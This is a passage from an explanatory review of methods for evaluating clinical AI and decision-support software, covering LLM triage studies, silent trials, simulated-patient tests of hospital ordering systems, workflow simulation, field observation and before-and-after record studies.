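Newer models also still make mistakes on their own. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three of them on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes recommended less urgent care than the patient needed and made major safety errors, particularly in acute and high-risk cases.

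*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (October 2026) reported a larger experiment with a recent system, offered to 5,960 US adults in the Google Health App. It compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an AI agent designed to help people prepare for a medical appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and about equally safe, and the agents' users were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. This is encouraging evidence that the design of a conversation can help users. But the study can't show whether the Oxford result would be different today, because its control group also had a chatbot and it measured clinicians' ratings and users' feelings, not whether people made correct decisions.

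### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 vignettes and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or D for going to the emergency department now.

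The result that drew the most attention was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses), meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. In all 33 errors, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All 64 responses were to four vignettes about either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

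This rate depended heavily on which emergencies were tested. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* covers four more emergencies with more obvious signs, such as stroke and severe allergic reaction, and all 128 of the chatbot's responses to those were correct. Combining the two sets gives an under-triage rate of 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the product misses emergencies in practice, because the cases were not chosen to match the mix that users bring. A reviewer also pointed out before publication that the 16 variants of a vignette are not 16 independent patients.

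The instructions also differed from an ordinary conversation, because they told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question. An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the results were misleading about real-world performance, and Medical Economics reported the company's argument that it had built the product for conversations with follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider their test conservative, because real users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice. The Oxford trial supports both points, but it can't settle whether the test is conservative, because a chatbot that is allowed to ask questions may recover some of the missing information.

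In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested the effect of the instructions directly. In March 2026 they gave 17 scenarios of their own to five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models were right 63.6% of the time with the exam-style instructions. Accuracy rose to 70.1%, a gain of 6.4 points before rounding, when the messages were written as a patient might type them and the answers were unrestricted.

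An additional experiment on an asthma case suggested that the cause was requiring models to answer with a letter. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. But two Claude models were right every time in both formats, so the effect depended on the model.

In October 2026 the researchers published a revised version with a second study, and this time natural messages lowered the score. They used the original 60 vignettes, kept all the medical facts, and varied the wording and the form of the answer separately across six models:

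| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Right on all vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's language | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's language | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their general claim that natural messages improve triage. The March scenarios had contained different information, and the comparison had changed several things at once. Forcing models to answer with a letter had made three models look much worse on the March asthma case, but in October, with messages in patients' language, it made the six models look better. An artificial protocol can therefore overstate a system's safety as well as understate it.

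Every response counted as under-triage in the last row's 50% figure recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours or sooner, and many said when to go to the emergency department immediately. For the diabetic patient without test results, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The two language models that graded the answers often recorded such conditional advice simply as a C. A doctor who reviewed 23 sampled responses rated 20 as safe, and also doubted that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to an emergency department. Three physicians had assigned the original label using clinical guidelines, so one doctor's disagreement doesn't prove it wrong, but it does show that some of the measured error depends on which doctors set the standard.

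Researchers, rather than real patients, wrote the natural messages. They included all the relevant facts and allowed only one reply. Yet 60% of the free-text answers in the October study gave advice that depended on information the model didn't have, and 37% included a question for the patient. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose giving the model scripted answers to its questions before scoring its final recommendation. That would be a fairer test of the model, but a script always supplies the right answer. The Oxford participants often didn't supply enough information, and measuring that loss still requires people.

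### Testing the product people use

Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not get access to ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested other models through application programming interfaces (APIs) instead of the consumer website. According to the log of the original test, ChatGPT Health ran on a different, smaller model, GPT-5 mini. The replication is therefore good evidence that the answer format matters, but it can't show that the product was safe. The Oxford trial has a similar limitation, because its participants used the researchers' own chat page instead of ChatGPT's website.

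*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, August 2026) measured how much GPT-5.3 Instant's answers differ between ChatGPT's website and the API. The researchers asked 401 multiple-choice questions through each, three times with web search and three times without, and collected 4,812 responses. The questions came from two benchmarks on social bias and safety, so the sizes of the differences may not apply to medical advice.

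Without web search, the website was 2.8 and 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the API on the two benchmarks. With search turned on, accuracy generally fell, and the website scored higher than the API on the safety benchmark, at 84.4% versus 80.6%. When the researchers repeated questions, between 6% and 21% got different answers, depending on the conditions. Only about 4% of the web pages cited for a question appeared in both the website's and the API's responses.

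An API test may therefore give roughly the right average and still miss what a particular user would see. In a health product, users also see features outside the model's written answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether ChatGPT Health displayed a banner linking to a crisis line when a user described suicidal thoughts. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. The banner never appeared for 10 of the 14 vignettes they tested. A test that collected only the model's text through an API could not have found this failure. Because OpenAI can change the banner without changing the model, testers would need to check it again after each product update.

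## Silent trials and tests of installed systems

The experiments described so far used cases that researchers had written or selected. A hospital that has bought the ward alert also needs to know whether it works with the hospital's own patients, record system and settings. Two methods can test this without exposing patients to the alert's mistakes. In a silent trial, the hospital runs the model on live data and hides the output from staff. In a test of an installed system, staff enter made-up patients and record what the software does. Both methods can reveal faults in data, timing and settings, but not how staff would respond to the alerts when treating real patients.

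### Running a silent trial

Technicians first connect the model to the data it would use after launch. A research file may list a blood pressure reading at the time the nurse took it, while the live system receives the reading only when she types it in. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds that live data reflect the actual mix of patients and the variation in how staff collect measurements, while older training data may not.

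In a silent trial, the scores go to a log that ward staff can't open. The team has to decide beforehand what to do if a researcher notices a very high score for a patient whom nobody is treating. If the researcher warns the ward, the trial is no longer silent for that patient. One solution is to read individual scores only after the patient has gone home.

Next, the team compares the scores with what happened to the patients. Staff continue to treat patients during the trial, which can distort this comparison. If the model flags a patient at 14:00 and a doctor independently starts the right treatment at 15:00, the patient may never deteriorate, and the team will then count a correct warning as a false alarm. The number of deteriorating patients also limits how precisely the team can estimate the model's sensitivity. If the model flags 40 out of 50, its true sensitivity could plausibly be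 anywhere from 67% to 89%. On a ward with a fifth as many such patients, the trial would have to run five times as long to be equally precise.

The team also counts the alerts that each shift would have received. If the invented ward's 135 alerts are spread over 90 days, that is three alerts every two days. But if the software recalculates the score every hour and a typical patient stays above the threshold for six hours, it could send 810 messages, or nine a day. The real number would depend on how soon nurses acknowledge each alert, which they cannot do in a silent trial.

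Timing needs a separate check. Suppose 12 of the 40 correct alerts come after a nurse has already called the doctor, and 8 more come less than ten minutes before the call. Sensitivity is still 80%, but only 20 of the 50 deteriorating patients (40%) get a warning that leaves much time to act.

Before seeing any results, the team should write down what would make it launch, change or abandon the alert. It might require warnings at least 30 minutes before the nurse's call for half of the deteriorating patients, a requirement the alert in this example would fail. The orthopaedic guide also recommends that, before clinical use, teams compare performance across patient groups and document how the model performs on unusual inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants. A silent trial can't measure whether the alert improves patients' health, so *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier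 outcome that is correlated with the one that matters.

### A kidney model that failed on new patients

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. These children usually have an ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and some have painful, invasive tests. The model was meant to predict from the first images which kidneys were obstructed and would need surgery.

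From August to December 2020, doctors at a Toronto children's hospital treated patients as usual while a separate team ran the model on the images from each visit. The researchers later looked up who had been selected for surgery. The table gives the results for the version that used images alone. An AUC of 0.5 means the model ranks kidneys no better than guessing.

| Model | Tested on | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
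|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A random fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Original, with file format corrected | First silent trial | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Retrained with the first trial's data | Second silent trial | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the model labelled every kidney as obstructed. The team suspected the new patients' ages or the side of the affected kidney, since both differed from the original data, but adding this information to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs, which discard some detail to save space, and the new ones were PNGs, which keep it. Cropping and adjusting both sets in the same way did not help, but saving the new images as JPEGs did. The earlier test could not have revealed the problem because its images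 came from the same collection as the training images.

The recovery in AUC makes the repaired model look better than it would in a clinic. The second silent trial covered 75 obstructed and 636 unobstructed kidneys. At the reported rates, the model would have flagged about 74 of the obstructed kidneys and 305 of the unobstructed ones, so only about one flag in five was correct. In a subgroup check, the final model detected every obstructed kidney in girls, but there were only six, too few to rule out a true miss rate of almost 40%.

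In the trial, Kwong and colleagues also found that getting a prediction took less than a minute on average and, from a questionnaire, that families did not know enough about how doctors would use the model. The trial did not compare the time of each prediction with the time of the surgeon's decision, a comparison that would be essential for a ward alert.

Alert counts would have been useful to hospitals that bought the Epic Sepsis Model. In the evaluation described earlier, at a large academic centre, the model raised alerts on 18% of hospitalised patients, and *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) reports that its AUC was 0.63. A silent trial could have given each hospital its own figures before nurses saw any alerts.

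Teams do not yet agree on what a silent trial should measure. A scoping review in *Nature Health* found large differences in how researchers ran these trials and no formal guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some trials used measures with no clinical use, and others reported only the bare minimum, without details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. Melissa McCradden, a co-author of both the review and the kidney study, wants silent trials to become mandatory. A requirement would achieve little without agreement on what to report, because a vendor could satisfy it by reporting an AUC and omitting the alert counts and timing. Hospitals that are offered silent trial results should ask for the alert counts and timing too.

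### Made-up patients in a live system

The longest-running large test of installed systems covers medication orders. The Leapfrog Group, a US non-profit founded by large employers and other purchasers of health care, uses the test to rate hospitals. The tested software mostly applies fixed rules, such as "warn if the patient is allergic to this drug", but hospitals could test AI in much the same way.

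A hospital downloads 10 to 14 fictitious patients with ages, diagnoses and laboratory results, and enters them into its working record system as if they had been admitted. A prescriber then orders specified drugs for them and records any warning or block. Almost all the dangerous orders in the test come from real cases in which patients were injured or died. Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) gives examples such as a tenfold overdose of the heart drug digoxin, or certain beta-blockers for a patient with asthma. (CPOE stands for computerized physician order entry.) The score is the percentage of dangerous orders that trigger a correct response, excluding orders for drugs the hospital doesn't stock.

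The test includes harmless orders because a hospital could otherwise get a perfect score by making its software warn about everything. Hospitals that report too many warnings on these orders don't get a valid result. A separate category covers low-priority drug combinations for which the software should not interrupt the prescriber, because needless warnings contribute to alert fatigue. Each hospital gets a slightly different test and has six hours to finish it.

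*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed results from 2,314 hospitals. The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. Basic checks, such as those for allergies and dangerous drug pairs, improved from 69.8% to 85.6%. More advanced checks, which often depend on details such as the patient's diagnosis or kidney function, improved from 29.6% to 46.1%. Hospitals chose whether to take part, so the national average was probably lower.

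More recent overall scores are about 75%, according to Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*. This is not strictly comparable with the 2018 figure, because Leapfrog has since changed the scoring and dropped the allergy questions, on which hospitals did very well. Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026) gives a more flattering number: 90% of hospitals met its standard in 2025, up from 66% in 2018. But that is the share of hospitals that passed. Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026) sets the pass mark at 60% of common serious errors, so a hospital can pass even if its software misses four dangerous orders in ten. (Prescribers must also enter at least 85% of inpatient medication orders by computer.)

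Publishing the results may encourage hospitals to improve. *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* (Holmgren and Bates, 2021) reports that, among 1,183 hospitals, those with negative public feedback improved by 8.4 percentage points more over the next year than those with positive feedback. The researchers did not assign the feedback at random, so other differences between the hospitals may explain part of the difference in improvement.

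### Why the same product scores differently

Co and colleagues tested Medi-Span, a commercial database of drug risks that many hospitals connect to their record systems. They ran it outside any hospital with every warning switched on, then compared its scores with those of the hospitals that used it. Both sets of scores leave out checks involving laboratory results and drug monitoring.

| Type of dangerous order | Medi-Span, all warnings on | Average hospital using it, 2018 |
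|---|---|---|
| Patient is allergic to the drug | 100% | 97% |
| Drug interacts with another | 100% | 78% |
| Drug is unsafe with the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36% |
| Drug is unsafe at the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Drug would be given by the wrong route | 50% | 95% |
| Overall | 94% | 66% |

Individual hospitals scored from 24% to 100% overall. On average, they caught 81% of the orders that could have killed a patient and gave no warning for the rest.

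Much of the difference probably comes from local settings. A hospital can choose how severe an interaction must be before a warning appears, how far a dose may exceed the recommended one, and which classes of drugs to check for duplicates. Missing data can also prevent a warning from appearing even when it is switched on. The software can't warn about a drug that harms a fetus if nobody has recorded the pregnancy. Hospitals did better than Medi-Span on orders for the wrong route, perhaps partly because many remove dangerous options from the ordering menu. A doctor then can't order a potentially fatal injection of the cancer drug vincristine into the spinal fluid.

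The brand of record system explained about 0.1% of the variation in scores among these hospitals. In Classen and colleagues' larger sample, which included many drug databases, it explained 9.9%. Co and colleagues also cite 2024 results from two hospital groups that used the same record system and drug database. Scores ranged from 69% to 93% in one and from 26% to 89% in the other.

Two of the five researchers work for Medi-Span's maker, which benefits if people blame hospitals' settings rather than the product. The wide range among hospitals with the same software still supports their conclusion. But the 94% isn't a sensible target for a hospital, because switching on every warning would overwhelm prescribers with unimportant ones.

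It is also unclear how much harm a higher score prevents. Co and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Leung and colleagues that found 43% fewer preventable drug injuries for every 5-point increase in the score. If the higher score caused that whole difference, 20 more points would prevent almost 90% of these injuries. Warnings alone are unlikely to have such a large effect, so the higher-scoring hospitals were probably safer in other ways too. The person taking the test also expects dangerous orders and has to write down each warning, whereas a busy doctor may dismiss the same warning unread.

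Co and colleagues recommend similar tests for AI in medication ordering at least once a year, because local data can differ and performance can drift. For the ward alert, staff could enter a fictitious patient with falling blood pressure and check that the right score reaches the right pager. This would test the connections better than the model, because a made-up patient with a dozen readings and no history may not resemble any patient in the training data. An odd score therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that the model fails on real patients.

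### Simulating the workflow on a computer

Before installing an alert, a hospital can also estimate how many staff it would need. *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Dorosan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two common methods. A discrete-event simulation moves simulated patients through steps such as admission, alert and treatment, where they wait if the nurse or bed they need is unavailable. An agent-based model gives each simulated patient and staff member rules of behaviour and lets them interact. The hospital can then vary the alert threshold and the number of staff to see, for example, whether the alert flags more patients than staff have time to treat.

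A simple queue shows why capacity matters. Suppose one nurse checks all the alerts in a hospital and needs 20 minutes for each on average, so she can handle μ = 3 an hour. If λ alerts arrive per hour, the average wait before she starts on one is

λ / (μ(μ − λ)) hours.

The formula covers one nurse. The last row of the table uses the corresponding formula for two.

| Alert threshold | Alerts per hour | Nurses | Average wait |
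|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.5 | 1 | 20 minutes |
| Low | 2.7 | 1 | 3 hours |
| Low | 2.7 | 2 | 5 minutes |

Lowering the threshold produces 80% more alerts but makes the wait nine times as long, at three hours, because the nurse has hardly any spare time to catch up after a busy hour. A deteriorating patient could die during that wait even though the alert was correct. Adding a second nurse makes the lower threshold workable.

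These formulas assume that alerts arrive at random moments and that nurses handle them in order. On a real ward, alerts would probably come in bursts after each round of measurements, and nurses would see the sickest patients first. A full simulation can include such details, but it needs data. A silent trial can provide the model's accuracy and the arrival times of the alerts, but the benefit of earlier treatment is harder to estimate. Published examples are also scarce. By April 2024, Dorosan and colleagues had found only 21 eligible studies in eight databases.

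The modeller also has to assume how nurses will respond to alerts. In the invented ward, lowering the threshold helped more patients only if nurses kept escalating enough of the true alerts despite the extra false ones. Neither a silent trial nor a made-up patient can show whether nurses would do so.

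## Watching and interviewing people at work

Researchers have to visit the ward to learn how nurses respond to the ward alert. In field observation, a researcher follows staff as they work and notes how they use the software. Researchers also use interviews and surveys to learn what staff believe they do and why. These methods often reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but they are poor at measuring how often those problems harm patients.

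### What the researcher records

An observer on the invented ward would write down when an alert appeared, who saw it, what that person was doing at the time and what happened next. She would also note things outside the software, such as a nurse copying the scores onto a sheet of paper at 08:00 because the only free computer is at the far end of the corridor.

That sheet is a workaround, a way to do a job without following the intended procedure, usually because the procedure is slow or blocked. Logs often miss workarounds because they record only what people do in the software. Here the log would show that the nurse opened the scores at 08:00 and not again until noon. An analyst might conclude that she ignored them all morning, when she was constantly checking the sheet and relying on its old scores.

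Staff also do work around an AI system that the system does not record. Sepsis Watch, a model at Duke University's hospital, sends alerts to rapid response nurses, who then inform the emergency doctors. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes how the developers asked a researcher, Madeleine Elish, to spend days shadowing and interviewing both groups. In a 2020 report, Elish and Watkins described how the nurses had to phone doctors about patients those doctors were already treating, and worked out how to raise an alert without seeming to challenge the doctor's judgement. A log would show the alert and perhaps a later order for antibiotics, but not how tactfully the nurse handled the call.

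Notes and interview transcripts soon run to hundreds of pages, so researchers code them, which means attaching labels to passages. A codebook defines each label. The passage "I write them down at eight because the computer's always taken" might get the labels "workaround" and "too few computers". Two researchers usually code the same material separately and then compare their labels.

Simple agreement can make the coding look more reliable than it is, because two people will agree on many passages by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

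κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two researchers each label 20 of 100 passages as workarounds. They choose 15 of the same passages and leave 75 of the same passages unlabelled, so they agree on 90%. If each had labelled 20% of the passages at random, they would still have agreed on about 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A high kappa means that the labels are clear, but it is no evidence that what the nurses said was true.

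### An ordering system that made 22 kinds of error easier

The best-known study of this kind concerns software without AI. In *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (2005), Koppel, Metlay and colleagues studied a 750-bed teaching hospital in Philadelphia where doctors ordered drugs by computer. Earlier researchers had mostly asked how many errors such systems prevent.

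Koppel, a sociologist, began with 14 open-ended interviews in which junior doctors talked about stress and the sources of prescribing mistakes. The team had not expected the ordering system to be a source, but the doctors kept mentioning it. The researchers then held five focus groups, shadowed 16 doctors and nurses, watched three pharmacists review orders and interviewed senior staff. Finally, they surveyed 261 junior doctors, almost 90% of those who regularly ordered drugs. Each stage supplied questions for the next, and together they revealed 22 ways the system made medication errors more likely.

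One involved doses. The screen listed the units the pharmacy stocked, and some doctors took these for clinical guidance. If the usual dose of a drug was 20 or 30 mg but the pharmacy stocked 10 mg tablets, the screen displayed 10 mg, and a doctor who rarely prescribed the drug might order that. The software worked as designed and correctly showed what the pharmacy stocked, but the doctor needed to know the usual dose.

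Another problem arose because the system spread each patient's drugs over as many as 20 screens and made cancelling a drug a separate step from ordering one. A doctor changing a dose could enter the new order and overlook the old one, and the patient could then receive both.

A third mechanism affects AI that reads hospital records. To record a dose, a nurse had to stop giving out drugs, find a terminal, log on, locate the patient and enter the time for each drug. Nurses said that up to 60% of their doses went unrecorded until later, sometimes until the end of the shift, when a nurse manager might enter them all with a single command. Doctors who needed the true time of a dose went to find the nurse. An analyst working from the records alone would see a complete list of times and have no reason to doubt it, and a model trained on those records would treat the times as accurate.

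The survey gives some idea of how common the problems were:

| Problem in the past three months | Reported at all | At least a few times a week |
|---|---|---|
| Used the screen to judge a low dose of an unfamiliar drug | 73% | 38% |
| Saw an unintended gap in antibiotic treatment | 83% | 40% |
| Felt unsure of a patient's drugs because of multiple displays | 72% | 46% |
| Had trouble telling which patient an order was for | 55% | 23% |
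| Cancelled a drug hours late because of the display | 51% | 22% |

In the survey results, the share of junior doctors who met a given problem at least a few times a week ranged from 22% to 55%. These figures don't support the statement in the paper's abstract that three quarters of the doctors observed each risk, and that this indicates the risks occur weekly or more often. The shares also can't be converted into error rates, because ten doctors may all have noticed the same patient's missed antibiotic, and a doctor who took a dose from the screen may have picked the right one.

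### The objections

David Bates, whose research had found large benefits from computerised ordering, made the most important criticism in *Computerized physician order entry and medication errors* (2005). Koppel's team measured perceptions of errors instead of counting errors, and left out the errors that the system prevented. If a hospital made 100 prescribing errors a month on paper, and a computer prevented 80 of them but added 10 new ones, the total would fall to 30, yet a study like Koppel's would report only the 10. Bates and his colleagues had counted both kinds at their hospital and found a net fall of more than 80%. But their hospital had written its own software and improved it over years, and Bates accepted that commercial products might perform differently.

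Critics also said the software was out of date. Chin (2005) reported in *Technology can cause medication errors, study finds* that its design went back to the 1960s and that the vendor no longer sold it. Koppel agreed that newer systems had fixed many of the problems, but told Chin that they had introduced new ones, which he had seen at other hospitals. The software's age is a good reason not to apply the list of 22 to a modern hospital, but it is a weaker objection to the method, because the way to find a new system's faults is to watch people use it. Even Bates wrote that hospitals must monitor and repair such systems after installing them, and that his own hospital had made thousands of changes.

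Koppel and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied one hospital and could not compare the computer system with paper. Researchers need records from before and after such a system is introduced to learn whether it raises or lowers the number of injuries or deaths.

### An accurate eye-screening model in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the photos to a specialist, often in batches covering several weeks, and results typically took another week or two. Google's model could detect signs of retinal damage with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, return a result within ten minutes.

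For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) made regular visits over eight months to observe and interview nurses at 11 clinics. A parallel study measured the model's accuracy.

The first difficulty was lighting. The camera photographs the retina through the pupil, which narrows in a bright room, and many nurses screened dozens of patients an hour in poor lighting. The designers had trained the model on high-quality images and set it to reject any image below a certain standard, to avoid unreliable predictions. It rejected more than a fifth of the images the nurses took.

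That rule protects accuracy, but under the study's procedure, any patient whose picture was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean lost wages and a long trip. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected picture, and some spent time retaking or editing it to get it accepted.

In a hypothetical clinic with 100 patients, 10 need a specialist and 20 have unusable pictures. Disease is equally common whether or not the picture is usable, so 8 of the 80 patients the model assesses need a specialist. With 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the model refers about 7 of those 8, plus about 4 healthy people. The quality rule refers the 20 patients with unusable pictures, 18 of them unnecessarily. The rule therefore causes 18 of the about 22 unnecessary referrals, and an accuracy figure based only on usable pictures would include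 none of those 18.

Slow internet connections added delays, because the system uploaded each picture for analysis. One nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in the first two hours, although people had been waiting since six in the morning. Clinics saw between 30 and 200 patients on a screening day, according to *AI-enhanced rapid diagnostic testing platform for mass opisthorchiasis screening*. At five an hour, even 30 patients would take six hours.

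The observers also saw benefits. The system sped up screening when it worked, and nurses could refer a patient with a positive result at once. One nurse told Beede and colleagues that doctors "don't believe us," and several had hoped, before using the system, that it would help them persuade doctors who dismissed their readings.

The most useful result was a new procedure that required no change to the model. As Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the team stopped automatically referring patients whose pictures the model rejected. Instead, an eye specialist first reviewed the picture with the patient's records and decided whether the patient needed to travel. The researchers worked for Google and had a reason to play down the problems, so their unfavourable findings are more credible than praise would have been. But a study of 11 clinics can't show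 how common such problems would be across the country.

### What later reports from Thailand found

The parallel study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), covered 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites and supported the model's accuracy. The model detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, against 84.8% for the regional retina specialists who checked every image as a safeguard, and its specificity was almost the same as theirs. Staff referred 31.5% of patients, but this figure includes referrals for unusable images and poor eyesight as well as for disease.

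A model can therefore be accurate even when the workflow around it is troublesome, and the accuracy study could not show whether patients got better care. In their commentary *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) called benefits such as better attendance at referral appointments "implied but unproven". They also noted that the slow connections and camera problems still had no validated solutions, and that a correctly referred patient might find no specialist available.

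In a later trial in Rwanda, described in *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, 51.5% of referred patients went to their appointment when they got an AI-supported result immediately, compared with 39.6% when they waited for a human grader. Even with immediate results, almost half didn't go. Google has since partnered with companies that aim to provide 6 million free screenings in India and Thailand over ten years. It is also studying implementation and cost-effectiveness with the Thai health ministry, which could address some of the gaps Yuan and Lee found.

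### Newer studies of imaging and note-taking

*Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies selected from 13,756 records. After trying out their codebook on five papers, two researchers separately coded whatever each study reported as helping or hindering the use of AI. They identified 37 themes, 20 of which were reported as helping in some places and hindering in others. A hospital therefore has to find out whether each one helps or hinders on its own wards.

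The underlying evidence is weak. Most of the studies focused on performance measures and did not directly report what helped or hindered, so the reviewers had to extract it from passing remarks. Twenty-four of the 38 were single-institution studies, and 18 reported a potentially relevant conflict of interest. Of the 37 non-randomised studies, Wenderott and colleagues rated 32 at serious or critical risk of bias and only one at low risk.

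In 2025 Shah and colleagues published interviews with 22 physicians who had used software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. The physicians generally found the software easy to use and its drafts easy to edit, but said it did not work for patients who spoke no English. Interviews like these are a good way to find out who cannot use a product, but they can't establish how many wrong statements doctors leave in the notes, because doctors can't report errors they didn't notice.

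Observation can also help trace an error to its cause. In *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, Biro, Pines and colleagues (2026) point out that an inaccurate note may come from the model's training data, a screen that makes review difficult or poor sound in the room. An observer in the room might notice a fan beside the microphone, which nobody could tell from the finished note. Biro and colleagues recommend that hospitals do their own structured observation and simulation, since few vendors supply systematic evidence on how clinicians find errors. Two of the five researchers work for Suki, which sells an ambient AI tool.

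### Being watched, and being asked

People may behave differently when someone is watching. In 2014 Srigley and colleagues used electronic counters on hand-hygiene dispensers in a hospital and found that staff used those within sight of an auditor about three times as often as those out of sight. A nurse with an observer beside her may likewise answer alerts she would otherwise ignore. Koppel wore a faculty badge while he shadowed staff, which could have made junior doctors more careful or less frank. Staff probably relax over the weeks, so Beede's repeated visits were an advantage over a single day. An observer can also check the logs to see whether response times were longer on shifts when she was absent.

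Interviews don't require an observer at the bedside, but they depend on memory and candour. In the Korean usability test, for example, the nurses' ratings were a poor guide to what they could do. Clinicians in a Kenyan trial rated an AI tool favourably, but such ratings don't measure whether patients recovered faster. Staff can report what annoys them more reliably than what they miss. If nurses say they check unflagged patients every four hours, a researcher should spend a few nights on the ward before relying on that account.

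### DECIDE-AI

Small live studies are useful to other hospitals only if they report on the users as well as the model. In 2022 Vasey and colleagues published DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for the first, small-scale evaluations of AI decision support in real care. These evaluations come after offline or silent testing and before large trials. The guideline came from a consensus process with about 150 experts and has 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones.

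It treats users as study participants, alongside patients. Researchers should report how they recruited users, who was eligible, what training users had and how much each one used the system. They should also describe how the AI changed the workflow, whether users kept to the intended procedure, and when and why they didn't follow its recommendations. If researchers studying the ward alert had noticed the folded sheet of paper, this guidance would require them to report it.

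Under the guideline, researchers should also report users' learning curves. Nurses might take 12 minutes on average to respond to an alert in the first week and 6 in the eighth, and an overall average of 9 would not show that they got faster. If the maker changed the software in week five, researchers should report that too, since the improvement might have come from the new version instead of practice.

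Researchers should explain in advance how they will define and detect errors. They should then report how often errors happened, their apparent causes and their possible effects on care. The report should separate faults in the AI's advice from faults in the surrounding software or hardware and from errors by users. The six evaluations of AI for respiratory failure described earlier did not make this distinction.

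DECIDE-AI covers what researchers report, so a poor study can comply if they report its weaknesses. Complying also doesn't make up for a small sample. If an alert contributes to one serious injury per 2,000 patients, there is about a 90% chance that a trial run with 200 patients will include no such injury.

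## Record studies of deployed systems

An injury that affects one patient in 2,000 probably won't happen while an observer is on the ward, but a hospital that admits 40,000 patients a year will have about 20 such injuries in its records. Hospitals routinely record when alerts appeared, what staff ordered and which patients died. Researchers can use these data to compare death rates before and after a system's launch, check how many of its alerts were correct, and count how often staff dismissed them. Because patients aren't randomly assigned to the old or new system, something else may have caused any difference.

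### Child deaths after a switch to computerised ordering

The most alarming before-and-after comparison concerns ordering software without AI. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) studied 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals to a children's hospital in Pittsburgh. They had expected the software to save lives. In the 13 months before the hospital introduced computerised ordering in October 2002, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.8%). In the five months afterwards, 36 of 548 died (6.6%), compared with about 15 expected at the old rate. After adjustment for other predictors of death, the odds of dying were 3.28 times as high as before (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

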